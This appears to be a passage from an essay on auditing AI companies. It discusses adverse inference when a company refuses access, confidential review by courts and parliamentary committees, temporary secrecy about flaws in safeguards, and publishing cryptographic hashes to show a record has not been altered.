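An auditor also needs a way to respond when a company refuses access. Brundage and colleagues want independent mediators to settle such disputes quickly. If the company still refuses without adequate justification, the auditor should draw an adverse inference, as other assurance systems allow. An auditor who could not get the panel's memo might then report that the company hadn't shown it was safe to go ahead. The company could still hide a document the auditor didn't know about. Of the proposal's four assurance levels, only the highest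 would let auditors rule out serious deception, and Brundage and colleagues don't think it is feasible yet.

Courts and parliaments can also receive secrets without publishing them. A judge can read a document in private or allow only the lawyers to see it. In Britain, the Intelligence and Security Committee of Parliament reads classified material and marks where it has removed text from its public reports. A similar committee could receive a minister's full reasons for rejecting a panel's advice on an AI model.

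Secrecy should also be temporary. Once the company has fixed the safeguards, a description of the flaw is much less useful to criminals, unless other models have the same flaw. The company should then publish the description or explain to the auditor why it still can't.

The company could publish a cryptographic hash of the record on 1 June to prove later that it hasn't rewritten it. A hash is a short code computed from a document, and changing even one letter of the document produces a different code. Nobody can read the record from the hash, but when the record comes out, anyone can check that the two match. The hash can't show that the chief executive gave his real reasons, so the auditor would still have to interview the people who discussed the release with him.
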